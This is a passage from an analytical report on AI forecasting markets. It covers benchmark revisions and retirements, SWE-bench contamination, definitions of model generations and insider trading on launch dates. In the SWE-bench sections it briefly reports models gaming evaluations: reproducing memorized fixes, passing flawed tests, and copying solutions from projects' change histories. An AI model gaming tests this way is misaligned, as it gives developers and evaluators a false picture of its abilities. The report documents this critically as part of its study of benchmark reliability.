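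Kalshi could learn more about progress from the same leaderboard by asking what the top score will be instead of which company will have it. If the top coding average is still about 86 at the end of December, it will have shown no visible gain in four months, whichever company is first. Someone would still have to check that the benchmark had room for higher scores.

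## When a benchmark is revised, abandoned or taken offline

Most benchmark questions stay open for months or years. In that time, the organisation behind the benchmark may correct faulty test problems, stop running the test or close its website. The question's rules then determine whether the old answer, a new one or no answer counts, but many question writers did not plan for such changes.

### The closure of Papers with Code

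Papers with Code was a free website that matched machine-learning papers with their code and kept thousands of leaderboards, to which anyone could add results. It was a convenient source for resolving questions about the best published score on a benchmark. CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025* reports that Meta, which owned the site, retired it around 24 July 2025 and that nobody maintained the leaderboards after that.

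According to Coursera, copies of the old data survive on GitHub and on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, but neither includes results published since July 2025. The copies are therefore enough to resolve most questions about dates before the closure, but not a question about the best score at the end of 2025. Even for June 2025, they lack any results that nobody had added before the closure.

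Under Metaculus' default rules, administrators would look for a functional equivalent before annulling a question that had relied on the site. CodeSOTA offers its own leaderboards as a replacement. But the best score on a leaderboard depends on how many results it collects, so a replacement that covers fewer papers may miss the record and understate progress, even if every figure it lists is right.

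A leaderboard question can also end without an answer while the leaderboard is still running. Metaculus' *Will a Gemini model be ranked #1 overall* (2025) asked about the Chatbot Arena rankings at the end of June 2025. Metaculus annulled it after 81 people had made forecasts.

### Revised problems and new versions

In the months after FrontierMath's launch, Eric Neyman asked on all of Manifold's FrontierMath markets what would happen if Epoch AI added a fourth tier of harder problems. On the market that followed AI Digest's survey, Eli Lifland answered that only the original problems would count. Lifland expected Epoch AI to share a separate score for them and promised to make a best guess if it didn't. The user Bayesian gave the same answer on the market about scoring above 85% before 2027, but didn't promise a best guess.

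This dealt with new problems but not with corrections to the old ones. Neyman had suggested using the original benchmark "modulo small tweaks/corrections", but Bayesian's reply didn't mention corrections. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In version 2, released a month later, Epoch AI corrected 123 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed five.

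Those changes are large enough to decide Bayesian's market. If version 2 counts as the original benchmark with its mistakes fixed, Claude Fable 5's 87% is enough to resolve YES. If only the original, uncorrected version counts, YES is much harder to reach. A score above 85% on all 300 problems requires at least 256 right answers, and Epoch AI left only 172 problems unchanged. A model that solved all 172 would still need credit on 84 of the other 128, where the answer key or the problem was faulty. Some of the faults were probably minor, but a better model could easily lose points by answering correctly where the key was wrong.

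The errors had also supported an argument about scaling. In early 2026 an automated trader on Bayesian's market bought NO several times, citing an Epoch AI analysis that "current architectures" hit a wall at around 70%. Epoch AI had only estimated the share of problems that the models of the time could solve if run repeatedly. It cited an error rate of about 7% from the benchmark's launch, but the true rate was far higher, so some of the problems that looked out of reach were faulty. The same trader used the 70% figure on Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >80% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?*, where the price was 45% in April.

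Epoch AI released version 2 of FrontierMath 18 days before the deadline of Polymarket's *OpenAI GPT score on FrontierMath Benchmark by June 30?* On 15 May, traders had given a 66% chance to a score of at least 60% and a 25% chance to at least 70%. The market's rules specified Epoch AI's leaderboard for Tiers 1–3 but didn't say which version of the benchmark counted. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reproduces Epoch AI's announcement that the new version raised scores across the board and that results for OpenAI's GPT Pro models would follow shortly. Traders therefore had to guess how much the corrections would raise the scores and whether Epoch AI would test the strongest GPT model before the end of June.

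The models' rankings stayed broadly similar, so questions about which company leads a benchmark can remain meaningful after a revision that makes a threshold question meaningless, although they are less informative about scaling. Version changes can affect these questions too. Chatbot Arena can rank models with or without an adjustment for style, because voters tend to favour long, heavily formatted answers, and switching the adjustment on can change the leader even with no new votes. Arena's operators also have a commercial interest in the companies they rank. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that the business had reached $100 million in annualised revenue from evaluations it sells to AI laboratories and other companies.

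AI Digest's survey for 2026 takes the opposite approach to Bayesian's. Under the rules copied in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, an updated version counts if its difficulty is comparable, and Lifland makes the final decision. Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. Repairing an impossible problem makes a test easier, so someone could reasonably argue that the new version isn't comparable, but keeping the old version would mean scoring models against answers known to be wrong.

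Even a correction to one problem can change how a question resolves when a benchmark has few problems. In January 2026, Epoch AI fixed a grading error in one Tier 4 problem and the wording of another. Each of the 48 private problems was worth about two percentage points. A model with 20 right answers scored 41.7% and one with 19 scored 39.6%, and those scores correspond to different answers on Manifold's market.

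The choice of benchmark version decided the outcome of Manifold's *Will an AI SWE model score higher than 50% on SWE-bench*, which covered 2024. SWE-bench tests whether models can fix real faults in open-source Python software. In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers had checked. The question's creator asked traders whether to switch to the new version. The market resolved NO. By December the best score on Verified was about 62%, according to Manifold's *Top SWE-Bench Verified score in 2025?*, so a switch would have produced a YES. The year's best unassisted score on the original benchmark was 29.38%, according to the resolution of a Metaculus question by romeodean (2024), *What will be the best score on the SWE-Bench (unassisted) benchmark*.

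### SWE-bench Verified loses its use

SWE-bench Verified scores became a standard part of announcements of new models, but OpenAI stopped reporting them on 23 February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI's staff wanted to know whether the models or the tasks explained the slow progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two faults, one that raises scores and one that lowers them.

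The first problem was in the tests that grade a solution. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its model o3 could not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned, and others checked for features that the description had left out, so a model could fix the fault correctly and still fail.

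The second was contamination, meaning that the tasks or their solutions were in the models' training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix, or specific details of the task description, for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning included a required parameter that it had memorized from the software's release notes.

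Other developers kept reporting scores. LLM Stats' *SWE-Bench Verified* lists developer-reported results for 90 models, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview first at 93.9%. A model with that score fails about 30 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI had found about 82 flawed tasks, so Claude Mythos Preview must have passed at least 50 of those, assuming it took the whole test. It may have remembered the fixes or guessed what the tests required, or the flaws may be less of an obstacle than OpenAI thought. The apparent slowdown at 80% and the later rise are therefore both weak evidence about whether scaling has hit a wall.

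Epoch AI marks SWE-bench Verified as "Flawed" but still publishes results for it. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, models' scores improved significantly in February 2026 because it upgraded the software, environments and token limits it uses for the test. A question resolved using Epoch AI's figures could have shown progress that month without a new model.

Several questions were still open when OpenAI withdrew. On Manifold's *Will Claude Sonnet 5 exceed 85% on SWE-bench verified?*, a trader linked to OpenAI's announcement and asked what would happen if nobody reported a score for the model, or if the benchmark changed. The creator, JaundicedBaboon, answered only the second part, saying that a renamed or significantly updated version would resolve the market NO. An automated trader put the risk of such a NO at 10–15%. At the midpoint of 12.5%, the market's price of 61% in May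 2026 would imply a 70% chance that the model passes 85% if the benchmark stays as it is. Reading the price as a forecast of the model's ability would understate that chance by nine points.

In May, traders on Manifold's *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher* gave 2026 an 82% chance. The market can be resolved using a paper, the official leaderboard or "another credible source", so OpenAI's withdrawal did little harm to it. Its deadline rule is a bigger problem, because the market resolves N/A if no model reaches 95% by the start of 2033. Someone who expects progress to stop at 94% has no answer to buy, and the prices add up to about 100% however likely that outcome is.

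The Metaculus question *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024) can stay open until 2061. Claude Mythos Preview's score would probably settle it, but a score that high no longer means what it did when the question opened.

As a replacement, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark developed by Scale AI. The next day a LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, warned developers not to switch. Its author had audited 100 of the tasks and found many tests that barely checked the required function, as well as one that only a wrong solution could pass. Scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. After its own audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted the recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken"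 tests* dates the retraction to 8 July 2026, less than five months after the recommendation.

The evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings when OpenAI reported that roughly 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had found that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. A Manifold market on the best SWE-Bench Pro score is due to resolve from Scale's leaderboard on 1 January 2027. If 30% of the tasks are broken, any score above 70% includes passes on some of them, so the market's upper answers partly depend on how models handle broken tasks.

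### Partial and late results

The organisers of AI Digest's survey for 2025 took unusual care over the rules but still had trouble with three of the answers. One concerned RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a human expert gets 1. The organisers settled on 1.13, but Epoch AI notes that Gemini 3 Pro got this score on only five of the seven problems. Nobody had tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which might have done better.

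The two missing problems matter because the maximum score varies by problem, from 1.25 to 2.53. The average maximum is 1.82 across all seven problems, but across five it could be from 1.54 to 2.03, depending on which two are missing. The five-problem average of 1.13 is therefore not quite what people had forecast, though it was very close to their median of 1.1.

OSWorld tests simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. The answer to its forecasting question changed from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI had published its analysis. The median forecast was 60%, so the correction doubled the error from 6.3 points to 12.6. An update in July had also altered most of the benchmark's tasks, and about a tenth rely on live data from the web. Changes in the test may therefore explain part of the gap between the forecast and the result.

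The third question asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' persuasion risk from medium to high. Forecasters gave this a 40% chance. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework it uses to rate such risks, and the question closed without an answer. The three remaining risk questions resolved YES. OpenAI may have had good reasons to drop the category, but a company can void a question that depends on its own rating.

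### How annulment biases the record

Benchmarks are often retired because models have become too good at them. If platforms annul the affected questions, they lose evidence of fast progress more often than evidence of slow progress. Suppose that 100 questions ask whether a model will reach some score, and that 60 would resolve YES if everyone kept running the tests. If early retirement annuls 40% of those 60 questions and 10% of the other 40, then 36 of the remaining 72 resolve YES, and the YES share falls from 60% to 50%.

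| | Would be YES | Would be NO |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 60 | 40 |
| Annulled | 24 | 4 |
| Scored | 36 | 36 |

In one example, 60% of the questions would have resolved YES, but after annulments only half of the scored questions do. Someone who forecast 60% on every question was right about the whole set but now seems too optimistic. Their Brier score rises from 0.24 to 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. An annulment in this example is evidence of progress, because questions that would have resolved YES are four times as likely to be annulled as those that would have resolved NO.

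This bias mostly doesn't affect ordinary threshold questions, because they resolve YES as soon as a model passes the threshold, even if the benchmark is later retired. The risk is greater for questions about the score on a fixed date and for thresholds near the top of a benchmark's scale. When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, the best score was 80.9%, below the 85%, 90% and 95% thresholds in the open questions.

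When nobody tests new models on a benchmark, the results are biased in the same direction even if no question is annulled. The last published score stays on the leaderboard, and a question about a higher one resolves NO. This nearly happened with RE-Bench, where the result depended on a single new model. Over several years, the benchmarks that remain in use also tend to be the ones models still find difficult, so a list of live leaderboards makes AI look weaker than a list of all the tests people once thought were hard.

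The bias can also go the other way. If the market on reaching 95% resolved N/A, evidence of slow progress would be lost. It's hard to say which effect is larger. Open Philanthropy (2023) found that 69 of the 111 AI questions it had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Some of the other 42 were not due yet, so the unresolved share isn't an annulment rate. But any study of accuracy has to use the questions that have resolved, and those are unlikely to be a random sample.

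### What each remedy costs

The simplest protection is to tie a question to an archived version of the benchmark, so that everybody knows which problems count and nobody can change the threshold's meaning after trading begins. However, the archived version keeps its errors, and somebody has to keep testing new models on it. Epoch AI has kept the first version of FrontierMath online, but outsiders can't run the test themselves because its problems are private. Anyone can run SWE-bench Verified because its tasks are public, but that is also why models had seen the solutions.

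Moving a question to a successor benchmark keeps it relevant, but the same score may represent a different ability. Costa compared the horizons of seven models on the old and new versions of METR's tasks. The slope on a logarithmic scale was 1.2, so a model with twice another's horizon on the old tasks had about 2.3 times its horizon on the new ones. Adding a constant to the old threshold would therefore not have been enough to convert it. Seven models are also too few for a precise conversion. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% change in the slope would take about 23 to 31 models tested on both versions, given similar noise and a similar spread of scores. A successor can also fail before the question is due, as happened with SWE-Bench Pro.

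A fallback source is easy to add and would have helped most with Papers with Code. It works badly when two available sources disagree. In November 2025, the creator of another Manifold market on FrontierMath was unsure whether to use Epoch AI's own evaluation, which ran models with weaker supporting software, or the highest score anyone had reported. A list of sources should give their order of priority and specify whether a lower source counts whenever a higher one has published nothing or only if the higher one has closed.

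A named judge can handle cases that nobody foresaw, such as a revision that changes two-fifths of the problems. For the Tier 4 market, Lifland can also include a model released in 2026 but tested after the end of the year. That discretion would have helped with RE-Bench. But traders have to predict the judge's opinion as well as the score. A judge also can't supply missing data, so Lifland's promised best guess at a score on the original FrontierMath problems would have settled the market but been poor evidence about AI.

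For most benchmark questions, the best rule is probably to count corrections to existing problems, exclude new problems, and let a named judge decide whether a larger revision is still the same test. The question should also name a second source in case the first closes. If these rules fail and the platform annuls the question, it should publish the last known score and the reason. Researchers could then check whether the annulled questions were mostly ones where AI was about to reach the threshold.

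## Questions about the launch of next-generation models

A launch question can be resolved by checking the date of the company's announcement on its website, which anyone can do without a leaderboard or an estimate of training compute. Deciding in advance which model will count as the next generation is harder, because the company picks the name and can change its plans while the question is open.

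### The wait for GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The next day, Metaculus opened H559's question on when OpenAI would announce GPT-5, and about 1,200 people eventually made forecasts. The gaps between the first four GPT models had been roughly 8, 15 and 33 months. Another doubling would have put GPT-5 near the end of 2028, but forecasters expected it much sooner. In December 2023, the Metaculus community median was September 2024, and traders on Manifold gave a 62% chance of a launch before 2025.

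On 28 May 2024 OpenAI announced that it had "recently begun training its next frontier model". Many traders had assumed this training began in 2023. That day, the probability of a GPT-5 release in 2024 fell from 68% to 50% on one Manifold market, according to the description of another, *Will we find out by 2026 that OpenAI abandoned an attempt*.

September 2024 passed without a GPT-5, and Metaculus' median moved into 2025. OpenAI released the model on 7 August 2025, according to its *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025). Metaculus shows the last community median, 14 August, beside the result, which makes the forecast look better than it was for much of the time the question was open. The December 2023 median was about eleven months too early. Forecasters could keep updating until the launch, and their final median was a week too late.

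A second question, Metaculus' *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (2024), had 113 forecasters and a final median of 12 August. That was two days earlier than the median for the announcement question, even though the public can't use a model before its developer announces it. The inconsistency presumably arose because a different and much smaller group answered the second question. Both questions resolved to the same hour on 7 August.

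Polymarket's traders also bet on when GPT-5 would become available to the public. Under the rule, which Struct reproduces, a product counted if it was named GPT-5 or was "recognized as a successor to GPT-4", as GPT-4 was to GPT-3. "Products labeled as GPT-4.5 or similar" did not count, and neither did a closed beta.

The successor clause protected traders against a change of name. When someone suggested a GPT-5 market to Polymarket's users in 2023, they pointed out that Microsoft had followed Windows 3 with Windows 95. The exclusion of GPT-4.5 protected traders against a modest upgrade being presented as GPT-4's successor. Both precautions were reasonable, but they assumed that a model called GPT-4.5 would be a smaller step than one called GPT-5, and GPT-4.5 probably used more training compute.

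### Why the number stopped tracking scale

OpenAI historically increased training compute around 100-fold with each whole-number generation, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). GPT-5 broke this pattern, and Epoch AI thinks it very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, though the exact figures are uncertain. It also thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt to build a model called GPT-5.

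In November 2024 The Information reported that an OpenAI model codenamed Orion had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. In December The Wall Street Journal described Orion as the GPT-5 project and reported that at least two large training runs had fallen short of researchers' hopes. In February 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that GPT-4.5 was the model the company had called Orion internally. The project that people had expected to become GPT-5 therefore came out under a name that Polymarket's rule excluded.

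Epoch AI attributes the smaller GPT-5 to a change in where extra compute helped most. Developers had typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. From about September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models made tripling the small post-training budget at least as useful as tripling the large pre-training one. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods give the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a model that would have needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training needs only $20 million of pre-training, with post-training still at $2 million.

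OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI argues that this would have taken too long. Experiments on a larger model need more time and compute, and good post-training data was scarce. Anthropic's models were also ahead at coding, and some people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Epoch AI is inferring OpenAI's reasons from outside, but its account explains why a company with growing resources would choose a smaller final training run.

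These figures cover only the final training run. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, even though its final run may have used less. *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* criticizes people for judging GPT-5 as if it were a scale-up in compute. That assumption is one reason the dispute over whether GPT-5 showed diminishing returns was so hard to settle.

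This saving in compute could not last. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training after eight months, and tripling it again would then greatly increase the total. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with far more compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

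### Four ways to define a generation

Matthew Barnett tried to avoid depending on a single definition in a Manifold market, *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) achieve over 50% resolution rate*, which used SWE-bench. The "next major release" was the next OpenAI model to meet at least one of three tests:

- OpenAI staff consistently called it GPT-4.5 or GPT-5.
- A credible source estimated that its training took more than 10^26 FLOP.
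- More than 70% of Barnett's Twitter followers considered it GPT-4's successor, if Barnett ran a poll.

These tests would have worked even if OpenAI had chosen a new name, since a very large model would have qualified whatever it was called. But when a model needs to pass only one of several tests, the loosest one tends to determine the result. GPT-4.5 met the first test on 27 February 2025, so on a plain reading it was the next major release and GPT-5 did not count. OpenAI reported SWE-bench Verified scores of 38% for GPT-4.5 and 74.9% for GPT-5, so the choice of model could reverse the answer.

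Different definitions would have pointed to different models:

| Definition of the generation after GPT-4 | First OpenAI model to meet it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI names it GPT-5 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 |
| Recognised successor, with GPT-4.5 excluded | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 |
| Any one of Barnett's three tests | GPT-4.5, 27 February 2025 |
| 100 times GPT-4's training compute | None known by September 2026 |

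The last row follows from Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A hundred times that is 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP, about four times the compute of the largest training run known in September 2026. So although OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and GPT-6 by then, no model was known to qualify as the next generation by the standard of the earlier GPT models.

A definition by name is the easiest to apply but has the least to do with scaling. A definition by successor status still works if a company renames its models, but it relies on a consensus about which model is the successor, and that may not exist when the company sells several families of models at once. A definition by compute is the most relevant to scaling but the hardest to verify, for the same reasons as in every question about record training runs. Barnett's poll would at least have produced a number, but the result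 would have depended on who followed Barnett and on when, or whether, the poll took place.

Metaculus asks forecasters when someone will release a model trained with a given number of orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-4, whatever the model is called. On 13 November 2025 the median for four orders of magnitude, or two generations at the old rate, was 31 May 2029. The median for GPT-6, also two generations after GPT-4, was two years earlier. Only 21 and 17 people forecast on the two questions, but the gap suggests that forecasters no longer expected the number in a model's name to track compute.

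Questions about smaller version increments can count a minor release but not a major one. Manifold's *GPT-5.5 released by...?* and a Polymarket market with almost the same wording, which appears in Struct's *Will GPT-5.5 not be released by April 30, 2026?*, counted any direct successor to GPT-5.4. A cheap "Mini" or "Nano" version would have been enough for a YES, but a model labelled GPT-6 would not. Traders who bet on rapid progress would therefore have won if OpenAI had released one of those small versions, but lost if it had skipped 5.5 and launched a new flagship generation.

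### Markets on models that never appeared

Anthropic announced in 2024 that it would release Claude 3.5 Opus later that year, but never did. That made it impossible to carry out the comparison in JaundicedBaboon's Manifold market, *Will Claude 3.5 Opus have a higher Chat Arena Elo than GPT-5?* Claude 3.5 Opus had to keep the higher Elo, a rating calculated from head-to-head results, for a full month after both models joined the leaderboard.

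Under JaundicedBaboon's rules, if OpenAI abandoned the name GPT-5, the market would use the model that OpenAI had said in May 2024 it was training. The rules had no similar provision for Anthropic. When a trader asked whether Claude Opus 4 could be used instead, JaundicedBaboon said no, and that the market would probably resolve N/A.

Another trader argued for NO instead, because the best version of Opus 4 was rated 1421, below GPT-5's 1432. The trader reasoned that Claude 3.5 Opus would surely have been weaker than its successor. That is plausible, but nobody outside Anthropic could test Claude 3.5 Opus. N/A is the fairer outcome, even though it removes a question whose premise failed because the company changed its plans.

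The market stood at 5% after GPT-5 appeared on the leaderboard. As in Pfau's market on fine-tuning compute, the price excluded the chance of an N/A resolution, which was much larger.

The Metaculus question group on a plateau had a similar gap, since one of its three models was Gemini 2 Ultra, which Google never released under that name. A developer disappointed by a large model may well cancel it or release it under a lower version number. Questions that name a future model are therefore most likely to go unanswered in some of the cases that matter most for detecting a scaling wall.

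The Manifold market on an abandoned attempt at GPT-5 covered those cases. It defined GPT-5 as "a scaled up version of GPT-4" under any name, and required a reputable news source to report that OpenAI had given up on a training run. Its creator later clarified that a run did not count as abandoned if it led to a released model, as GPT-4.5's did. The definition suits the study of scaling, but a trader noted that the public would be unlikely to find out about an abandoned run. The market stood at 15% in the second half of 2025. If only half of all abandoned runs become public, 15% would correspond to a 30% chance that OpenAI had abandoned one.

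### From a deadline ladder to a distribution

People who want to know when a model will appear can read a deadline ladder as a probability distribution over dates. Each price covers everything up to its deadline, so subtracting one price from the next gives the probability of a launch between the two. Manifold's ladder for GPT-5.5 had these prices on 19 April 2026, after the contracts for 7 and 15 April had resolved NO:

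| Period | Price for a launch by the end of it | Probability of a launch within it |
|---|---|---|
| 19–30 April | 83% | 83 points |
| 1–15 May | 87% | 4 points |
| 16–30 May | 88% | 1 point |
| 31 May–15 June | 90% | 2 points |
| 16–30 June | 92% | 2 points |
| Later or never | – | 8 points |

The ladder also gives the chance of a launch after a delay. If April had ended without a launch, 17 percentage points of probability would have remained, 4 of them in the first half of May. The chance of a launch in that half-month would then have been 4/17, or 24%. If there had still been no launch by mid-May, the chance for the second half of the month would have been 1/13, or 8%. There is no obvious reason for such a sharp drop. The market had only 17 traders, and an error of one or two points in a price changes these results a lot when so little probability remains.

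Miller (2026), in *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks*, reports that Polymarket's odds of a launch by 23 April rose from 64% to 93% within a week, and its odds of a launch by 30 April from 89% to 98.9%. The difference between the two, which is the implied probability of a launch from 24 to 30 April, fell from 25 percentage points to about 6. Traders already thought GPT-5.5 was likely to launch by the end of April, and most of the rise in the 23 April odds came from their expecting it a week earlier.

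Polymarket also offered a separate contract for each possible release day, plus one for no release by 30 April. The contracts' prices give the distribution of release dates without subtraction, but this format splits the trading among many contracts.

### Whether and when

Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, a paper from October 2026, used ladders to separate two things that a single price mixes together. They studied 338 Polymarket ladders on geopolitical conflicts. For each one they write

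F(d) = π × G(d)

where F(d) is the probability that the event happens by deadline d, π is the probability that it happens by the last deadline on the ladder, and G(d) is the probability that it happens by d if it happens within the ladder at all.

One example is the US strike on Iran of 28 February 2026. A week earlier, the contract for a strike by 28 February cost 20 cents, and the contract for one by the end of the year cost 75 cents. So π was 75% and G was 0.20/0.75, or 27%. Someone who saw only the first contract would have thought a strike unlikely, when traders thought it likely but expected it later.

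Fan and colleagues measure how much traders knew about dates by comparing each ladder with a forecast that has the same π but gives every remaining day the same chance. For the GPT-5.5 ladder, that forecast would put about 34% on a launch by 30 April, while the traders put 83% on it. Fan and colleagues score the difference in bits, where one bit means doubling the probability placed on what happened.

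On an average day, the geopolitical prices gave 0.25 bits of information about whether an event would happen and 0.04 bits about when, so about one eighth of the information concerned timing. The confidence interval for the timing figure includes zero. Nearly all of the timing information came from days when traders already thought the event more likely than not.

Scheduled events were much easier to forecast. One day beforehand, the main contract was priced at 50% or more for all 51 central-bank decisions in the comparison, but for only 56% of the geopolitical events. A model launch resembles both, because the company sets a date in advance, as a central bank does, but usually keeps it secret until shortly before.

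The one-eighth figure probably doesn't carry over to launches, because there is little doubt that a large company will release another model. With π at 92%, most of what traders could still learn about GPT-5.5 was its release date. This makes launch questions unhelpful as a test of scaling. If a company stopped launching new generations, that would be evidence about the returns on its investment, but prices near 100% leave little room to forecast such a stop, and a shift of a week or two in the release date is hardly any evidence about returns.

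Fan and colleagues also find that the whole ladder gives better short-term warnings than a single contract. When a probability of 50% or more counted as a warning of an event within seven days, 44.5% of warnings from the whole ladder were right, compared with 24.1% from the nearest suitable contract. The single contract gives too many warnings because its deadline can fall well after the seven days end. On 19 April, the 83% probability of a GPT-5.5 launch covered about twelve days. If the daily chance stayed the same each day until the launch, the probability of a launch within seven days was 1 − 0.17^(7/12), or about 64%.

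### Trading on inside information

Many employees know a model's launch date before it is public, and people have traded on such information since at least GPT-4. In *How well did Manifold predict GPT-4?*, a Manifold employee describes meeting people at social events who claimed to have inside information and to be betting on it. Insiders can still lose if the plan changes. One of these people had bet everything on a launch by a certain date and lost when OpenAI reportedly delayed it.

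The price of an early GPT-4 launch also jumped on 9 March 2023, after a Microsoft Germany executive said publicly that the release was imminent. The employee suspected that insiders caused some earlier spikes, but noted that they would have earned more by placing a large standing order slightly above the current price. A clever insider may therefore trade without causing a spike, and a trader with no inside information may cause one.

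Market prices do not always reflect inside knowledge. Microsoft released its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and traders gave a 50–60% chance that it ran on GPT-4. It did, and people at Microsoft and OpenAI must have known. The case also shows that a question about a model's launch has to define "launch", because the public was using GPT-4 for weeks before OpenAI announced it.

Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* reports that a handful of accounts on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, bet that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts made more than $13,000 between them. The timing of the bets is grounds for suspecting insider trading, but the traders could also have followed public hints or been lucky.

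The GPT-5.5 prices rose in April 2026 after a leak from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Miller calls the source less credible, though traders evidently believed it. Trading on the 23 April contract had reached about $75,000, but an order of $930 was enough to move the price by five points, so one employee could have moved it much further with a month's savings.

Fan and colleagues decompose trading profits the same way they decompose prices, which helps show what an insider is paid for. For example, a trader might have bought 100 YES shares in Manifold's 30 April contract for GPT-5.5 at 0.83 mana each. With π at 0.92, G was about 0.90.

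| | Profit from "whether" | Profit from "when" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch by 30 April | 7 mana | 10 mana | 17 mana |
| Launch in May or June | 7 mana | −90 mana | −83 mana |

In both cases the trader earned 7 mana for correctly predicting that GPT-5.5 would come out by the end of June. The rest of the trader's gain or loss depended on the release date. Across the geopolitical ladders, gains and losses on timing totaled $836 million, compared with $662 million on whether events would happen.

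Fan and colleagues estimate that 1.4–3.8% of the accounts they tested had real skill at timing, and the top 1% of those with timing profits made 80% of the money. But recent purchases by these accounts didn't help predict an event within days any better than current prices alone. They conclude that timing profits alone do not show that someone knew a date in advance. The same caution applies to the GPT-5.2 bets, although a company's employees are in a better position to know the launch date of its model than most traders are to know about a military strike.

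Insiders make launch prices more accurate in the last few days before a release, at the expense of the people who trade against them. That accuracy is a poor reason to trust the same platform's forecasts about scaling, because an employee who knows that a model will launch on Thursday can push the price to 95% however well the model performs.

### GPT-6 arrives early

On 1 November 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for OpenAI's release of GPT-6 was 9 March 2027. Sixteen people had contributed, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 26 September 2026 to 15 December 2027. By 13 November, with 17 people, the median had moved to 27 May 2027 and the start of the middle half to 27 October 2026. The median probably moved 79 days in under two weeks more because the group was small than because of news from OpenAI.

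OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). That was six months before the first forecast's median, almost nine months before the second's, and earlier than the middle half of either forecast.

How early the release was depends a little on what "release" means. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) describes a launch in stages. *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (Hall, 2026) reports that Business and Pro customers began to get access a day after the announcement. OpenAI dates "GPT-6 and Intelligent UI for everyone" to 7 October, 34 days after the launch. If a question had required access for all users, that date would have fallen inside the middle half of the forecast from 1 November, but outside that of the forecast from 13 November.

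Traders were closer by the summer, when they had much more information. On 19 August, Polymarket traders gave a 59% chance of a launch by 15 September and a 72% chance by 30 September, according to yam News' *OpenAI新AI模型數週內問世？* (2026). On Myriad, a smaller platform, traders gave about a 39% chance to the week from 31 August to 6 September, when the launch took place.

The chance of a launch by the end of September had been higher in July, at about 78%. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it had slowed the release because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities, which OpenAI defines as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The announcement probably explains part of the fall in price. OpenAI was holding the model back because it might be too capable, so it would have been a mistake to read the lower odds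 of a September launch as a sign that scaling was failing.

An early launch is also weak evidence that scaling has continued. It shows that OpenAI had a model it was willing to call GPT-6 sooner than a small group of forecasters expected. Larger training runs could explain this, but so could better post-training, pressure from Anthropic and Google, or a looser standard for using the next number. Suppose the chance of a launch by early September 2026 was 25% if scaling had continued and 20% if it had stalled. Someone who had considered the two equally likely should then have raised their probability of continued scaling only to 56% after the launch.

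GPT-6's benchmark results are much better evidence that AI was still improving quickly, but they don't show why either. In its launch post, OpenAI credits large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. This is consistent with Epoch AI's prediction that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Checking this prediction would require an estimate of GPT-6's compute, and in September 2026 the largest training run on Epoch AI's list was still Grok 4's, from 2025.

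## What the pooled forecasts implied about continued scaling

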